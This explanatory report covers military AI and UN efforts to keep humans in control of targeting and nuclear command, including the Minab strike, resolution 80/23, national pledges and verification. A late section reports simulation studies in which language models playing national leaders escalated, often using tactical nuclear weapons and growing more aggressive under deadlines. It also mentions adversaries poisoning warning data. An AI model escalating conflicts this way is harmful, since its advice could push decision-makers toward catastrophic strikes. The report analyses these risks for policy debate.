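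States told Guterres that automation bias results from insufficiently trained operators, and one experiment partly supports them. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a security-themed identification task, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that training may help, but that a short introductory course could leave an operator more trusting of AI than before.

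### The strike on Minab

The 2026 war in Iran is the most prominent case so far, but the evidence about AI's part in it is incomplete. Klare reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, to help identify targets during the US-Israeli airstrikes of February to April. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

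A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each check could have taken longer, because teams work in parallel and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before. If a proper check took one analyst two hours, 250 analysts working eight-hour shifts could check a thousand targets in a day. The pace alone doesn't prove that the review was careless. The number of people who did the checking, and how much of it they did in advance, would be much better evidence.

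Press reports citing US officials attribute the Minab strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outdated intelligence could have led to the same strike without AI if an old record still listed the site as military. Ignoring warnings would be the fault of the people in charge. Only over-reliance on AI concerns how people used the software, and it is the vaguest of the three causes. Officials may find it convenient to blame a machine for a decision that people made.

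Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it may be right. But software can contribute to a disaster without malfunctioning. A program that correctly processes an old record and puts the result on a clean, confident-looking list has worked as designed, but it may also have made the record look more recent than it was.

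At the time, Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026).

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public record does not show whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only displayed it after people had already chosen it. Nor does it show who gave the warnings or what the reviewers saw before they approved the strike. Minab is good evidence that a strike can go terribly wrong in a campaign that uses decision support, but not yet that the software caused the error.

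### Are accuracy and existing law enough?

Supporters of targeting software compare it with the people it assists, who get tired and frightened and miss things. The states that endorsed the 2026 REAIM summit text agreed that military AI, when appropriately applied, can improve the protection of civilians and help armed forces comply with the law. Several states made similar points to Guterres, and some added that AI could help investigate civilian deaths. They also noted that humanitarian law does not categorically prohibit AI. On this view, the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution already bind every commander, and a new treaty would only cause delay.

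The claim about accuracy is plausible, and a ban on all decision support would rule out tools that could save lives. But the harm also depends on the number of strikes. In another invented case, an army strikes 100 targets a day and gets 10% of them wrong. If software halves the error rate but lets the army strike 1,000 targets a day, the number of wrong strikes rises from 10 to 50 a day. A faster campaign might also end the war sooner, so the total harm could rise or fall. Klare reports that participants at the UN's June 2026 meeting in Geneva also worried that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement.

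The legal claim is partly right too. Commanders must already do what is feasible to verify a target, so a commander who approves a list without reading it is probably breaking existing law. But the law does not specify how much checking is feasible when software produces 585 names in an afternoon. An army could buy a fast system, assign it three reviewers and then say that nothing more was feasible. Guterres's remark that important questions remain about how the law applies seems fair.

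Critics reply that formal human approval may not amount to control. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposes a moratorium and sets conditions for lifting it. Armed forces would have to keep the speed and scale of their systems within users' "cognitive capacities" and ensure that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice. The concern that human approval may be only a formality is the best argument for discussing decision support alongside autonomous weapons. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm peace research institute, did so when it compared the two on legal questions and the risk of unintended harm.

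The reply does not show that human review is always a formality, and armed forces could test whether it is. They could measure how long reviewers spend on each recommendation and how many they reject. They could also add known false targets to the list and count how many the reviewers approve. In the invented town, a competent reviewer would reject about 85% of the flags, so an approval rate close to 100% would be a clear sign of failure. In its agenda for Geneva, UNODA asked states what forms of supervision, override and "decision-validation" are necessary. These tests would be a concrete answer, and a government could adopt them before everyone agrees on what "meaningful" means.

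## Why does the UN want humans to keep control of nuclear command?

A mistaken order to use nuclear weapons could kill millions of people within an hour, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. Guterres therefore wants people, not machines, to make any decision on nuclear use. The General Assembly has gone further and demanded human control over the whole command system. Most nuclear-armed states accept some version of the principle, but none of the nine voted for the Assembly's text.

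### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state manages its nuclear weapons and orders their use. Specialists often write "NC3", for nuclear command, control and communications. In a state that believes it is under attack, the work passes through six links:

1. **Sensors.** Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, and radars follow the missiles. AI could separate real launches from noise.
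2. **Warning assessment.** Officers judge whether the signals mean an attack, a test or a fault. AI could estimate how likely an attack is.
3. **Advice.** Commanders brief the leader and present options. AI could forecast the enemy's next move or draft a list of targets.
4. **Decision.** The leader orders the use of nuclear weapons or holds back.
5. **Transmission.** Staff send a coded order to the crews. AI could route it around damaged equipment.
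6. **Launch.** Crews confirm that the order is genuine and carry it out.

A promise to keep a person in charge of the decision covers only the fourth link. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so the leader may have only minutes to choose. If the briefing gives a 97% probability of attack and three options, all of them strikes, the leader still decides but has no time to find out where the 97% came from or why the options didn't include waiting.

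Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, calls a "human in the loop" necessary but clearly insufficient, because he expects leaders under stress to lean on a computer's advice. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, also worries about plans to join nuclear and conventional command networks, because a cyberattack on the conventional part could then look like an attempt to disable the nuclear part.

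No state has ever faced a nuclear missile attack, so nobody can test the software on the event it is meant to detect. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes the resulting shortage of training data and benchmarks, and warns that a system may do well in simulations but fail in real operations. An adversary could also tamper with the data so that the software ignores a particular threat, and the flaw might stay hidden until a crisis.

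Shared software can also weaken the usual protection against false alarms, which is to compare independent sensors. Suppose satellites and radars each give a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks, for unrelated reasons. Both will be wrong together about once in a million checks. But if the same program interprets both, and one in ten of the satellite false alarms comes from a flaw that also causes a false radar alarm, joint false alarms will occur about once in 10,000 checks. That is a hundred times as often, though neither sensor is less reliable than before. These figures are invented, but the problem would arise wherever two sources of warning depend on one model.

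### What UN officials have said

Guterres told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "any decision on their use must rest with ..." (UN Transcripts, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). He had used nearly the same words in the Secretary-General's report that June, where he urged all nuclear-armed states to agree to this.

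Both statements concern the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither rules out AI in sensors, warning or advice. Several states, however, told Guterres they were worried about any integration of AI into nuclear command. The news report *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (Deen, 2026) attributes to the UN the view that such integration is "an unacceptable risk to global security", which is stronger than Guterres's wording.

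UNODA's best-known warning is about speed. According to UNRIC, the office has cautioned against "flash wars", in which algorithms escalate a crisis before people can intervene. The warning was about AI and conflict in general, but it could also apply to nuclear forces. For example, one country's software might classify a military exercise as preparation for war and recommend a higher alert. The other country's software would detect the alert and recommend dispersing missiles, which the first country's software would then treat as confirmation. Even if people approved every step, they might be reacting mainly to the output of each other's software.

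No statement by Ebo on AI in nuclear command could be found, although he speaks about nuclear weapons. UNODA lists him as a speaker at an event for Nuclear Victims Remembrance Day in March 2025.

### Resolution 80/23

Mexico brought a draft resolution on the subject to the First Committee in October 2025. Its representative stressed that the draft created no new process and had no budgetary implications, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

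The text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs. In them the Assembly:

- demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI;
- urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", to put those policies into operation, and to report on them voluntarily where national security allows;
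- stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, worked out in existing forums;
- puts the subject on the provisional agenda for its next session, which began in September 2026.

The resolution uses the strong verb "demands", but it is not binding. Its demand covers the whole command system, including the warning and advice that Guterres's formula leaves out. However, the Assembly did not define control or oversight, and it did not prohibit any use of AI. The request for published policies applies only to "nuclear-weapon States", which normally means the five that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. That excludes India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

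Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: Russia, the United States, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations press account. Pakistan, India and China, the remaining nuclear-armed states, abstained.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave one reason for voting no. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, France said the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and repeated their commitment to human control. Their criticism of the drafting was fair, since the only benefits the Assembly mentioned concerned disarmament and its verification, but it was a weak reason to oppose the text. Australia and Switzerland made similar complaints and voted in favour, while Japan and India abstained. RSIS suggests that the opponents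 wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct, which explains the vote better than the complaint about benefits does.

Russia's representative said that nuclear uses of AI were inseparable from the wider strategic balance, and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in talks about them. He called the initiative premature because governments had not agreed what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. The complaint about definitions is fair. Switzerland, which supported the resolution, also said that the text neglected what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The claim that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants is harder to accept, because fallout and famine would affect other countries too.

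Egypt regretted that the sponsors had made the draft much less ambitious in an effort to win over the nuclear-armed states, which "still elected to turn their back". The concessions won none of those states' votes, though they may have won others.

### Who has promised what

The national pledges sound alike and differ in what they cover.

| Date | Who | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
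| September 2024 | States endorsing the Seoul summit text | The same |
| November 2024 | China, United States | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| November 2025 | India | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Russia | Human judgement plays a "decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| 2026 | United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions |

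The word "informing" matters because it extends a state's promise of human control beyond the decision itself to the warning and advice that inform it.

Washington had been asking other countries to adopt its pledge for some time. In May 2024 the State Department official Paul Dean invited China and Russia to match it, according to AIT's *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI* (2024). The Blueprint for Action from the Seoul summit, published by REAIM (2024), repeated the Western wording that September, but China did not endorse it. Two months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the narrower wording in their joint affirmation, which was still an achievement because it committed two rivals to the same statement.

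The American position has changed more than the table suggests. Kimball notes that a 2023 draft of the US-led political declaration on military AI contained the nuclear pledge, but the published version does not. The 2026 wording, in Washington's report to the NPT review conference, still covers "informing". But keeping a human in the loop could mean less than keeping "human control and involvement", because a person can be present in a process without controlling it.

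The main new statement in 2026 came from Russia, whose report to the conference called the decisive role of human judgement an "immutable constant". Six months earlier, Russia had told the First Committee that commitments in this field would be speculative until everyone agreed on the terms. All five NPT nuclear powers have now made some pledge, but they have not agreed on a common text, and Kimball finds no sustained talks among them about how each puts its pledge into practice. The conference ended without a consensus document.

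Armed forces have meanwhile kept adopting AI. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, for analysing large streams of data. This use is compatible with the American pledge, but it means the pledge will be tested in the steps leading up to the decision.

### Do people judge better than machines?

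Advocates of human judgement usually cite a Soviet false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a satellite warning system reported first one and then several American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The sensors had registered sunlight on high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

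Petrov worked in warning assessment, the second link, and never had authority to launch anything. A state could therefore keep its promise to keep humans in control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons" and still replace someone in his job with software, which is a good argument for the broader pledges.

It is a weaker argument that people are generally better than machines. Another officer might have passed the alarm on, and a better detection system would not have raised it. People can also cause a false alarm in a system that works properly. In November 1979, live American warning screens showed data from a training exercise as a Soviet attack. Officers then checked the sensors and found no missiles. In both cases, it helped to have an independent source of information and someone with the time and willingness to check it.

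Another kind of evidence comes from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated to some degree, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. Nuclear strikes were rare, and the most extreme behaviour came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

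Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in early 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but became far more aggressive in games with a deadline.

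We can't predict from these results what a government would do. Twenty-one games is a small number, no lives were at stake, and companies have since released newer models. Payne did not run human players through the same games, so we can't conclude from the 95% that people would have been more careful. No government has proposed giving a language model the decision. The results matter more for the third link, because a commander might well ask such a model for options. Missile crises always have a deadline, so it would be dangerous to rely on a model whose advice changes under one.

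### Could AI make nuclear command safer?

India told the First Committee that AI might improve nuclear command and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Several states had told Guterres that better awareness of a situation could help calm a conflict. This argument deserves more attention than the Assembly gave it. A program that recognised sunlight on clouds would have spared Petrov his dilemma, and faster analysis could leave more time for thought. If assessment takes 12 of the 30 minutes before impact, and sending and carrying out an order takes 8, the leader has 10 minutes to decide. If software cut the assessment to 7 minutes, the leader would have 15.

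But the leader gains those five minutes only if the armed forces pass them on, and the forces could instead use the time to prepare more strike options. Kimball warns that AI able to track submarines and mobile launchers could make the other side doubt that its forces would survive a first strike. In a crisis, that side would have a reason to fire early, and any time gained through better warning could disappear.

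Software that looks for reasons why an alarm might be false is safer than software that proposes targets, because proposing targets adds pressure to act. Kimball wants states to keep AI out of nuclear target selection, physically disconnect warning software from launch systems, and give up plans for prompt retaliation. That last step would probably do more to protect human judgement than any rule about AI, because a leader who could safely wait a day wouldn't need an answer in ten minutes. It is also the hardest to achieve, since it requires changing nuclear strategy.

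### How could one state check another's pledge?

At present, outsiders could not verify that a state keeps humans in control of its nuclear command. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show what software an officer consults in a bunker. A government could show inspectors one version of the software and install another the next day. It also has good reason to refuse inspections, because details of its command system would help an enemy attack it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September 2025 that countries which may not trust each other need verifiable agreements, and that researchers are working on software and hardware methods of verification. Nuclear command would be among the last systems a state allowed anyone to check with these methods.

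The narrow pledge needs less checking than the others, because few leaders want a machine that can start a nuclear war without them. The exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to make retaliation possible in that case, although published accounts say officers in a bunker controlled the final step. The broader promise about "informing" decisions is harder to trust, because a military that thinks its rival's analysis is faster will be tempted to automate more of its own analysis, and nobody outside would see the change.

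Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states regularly tell a standing group of government experts what AI they use and how they limit its risks. These reports would not prove compliance, but they could be more useful than another general pledge. Without revealing any code, a state could disclose how many people must agree that an attack is under way, whether its satellites and radars rely on the same model, and whether any AI output can reach a launch system without a person entering it. Rivals could compare these disclosures with their own intelligence.
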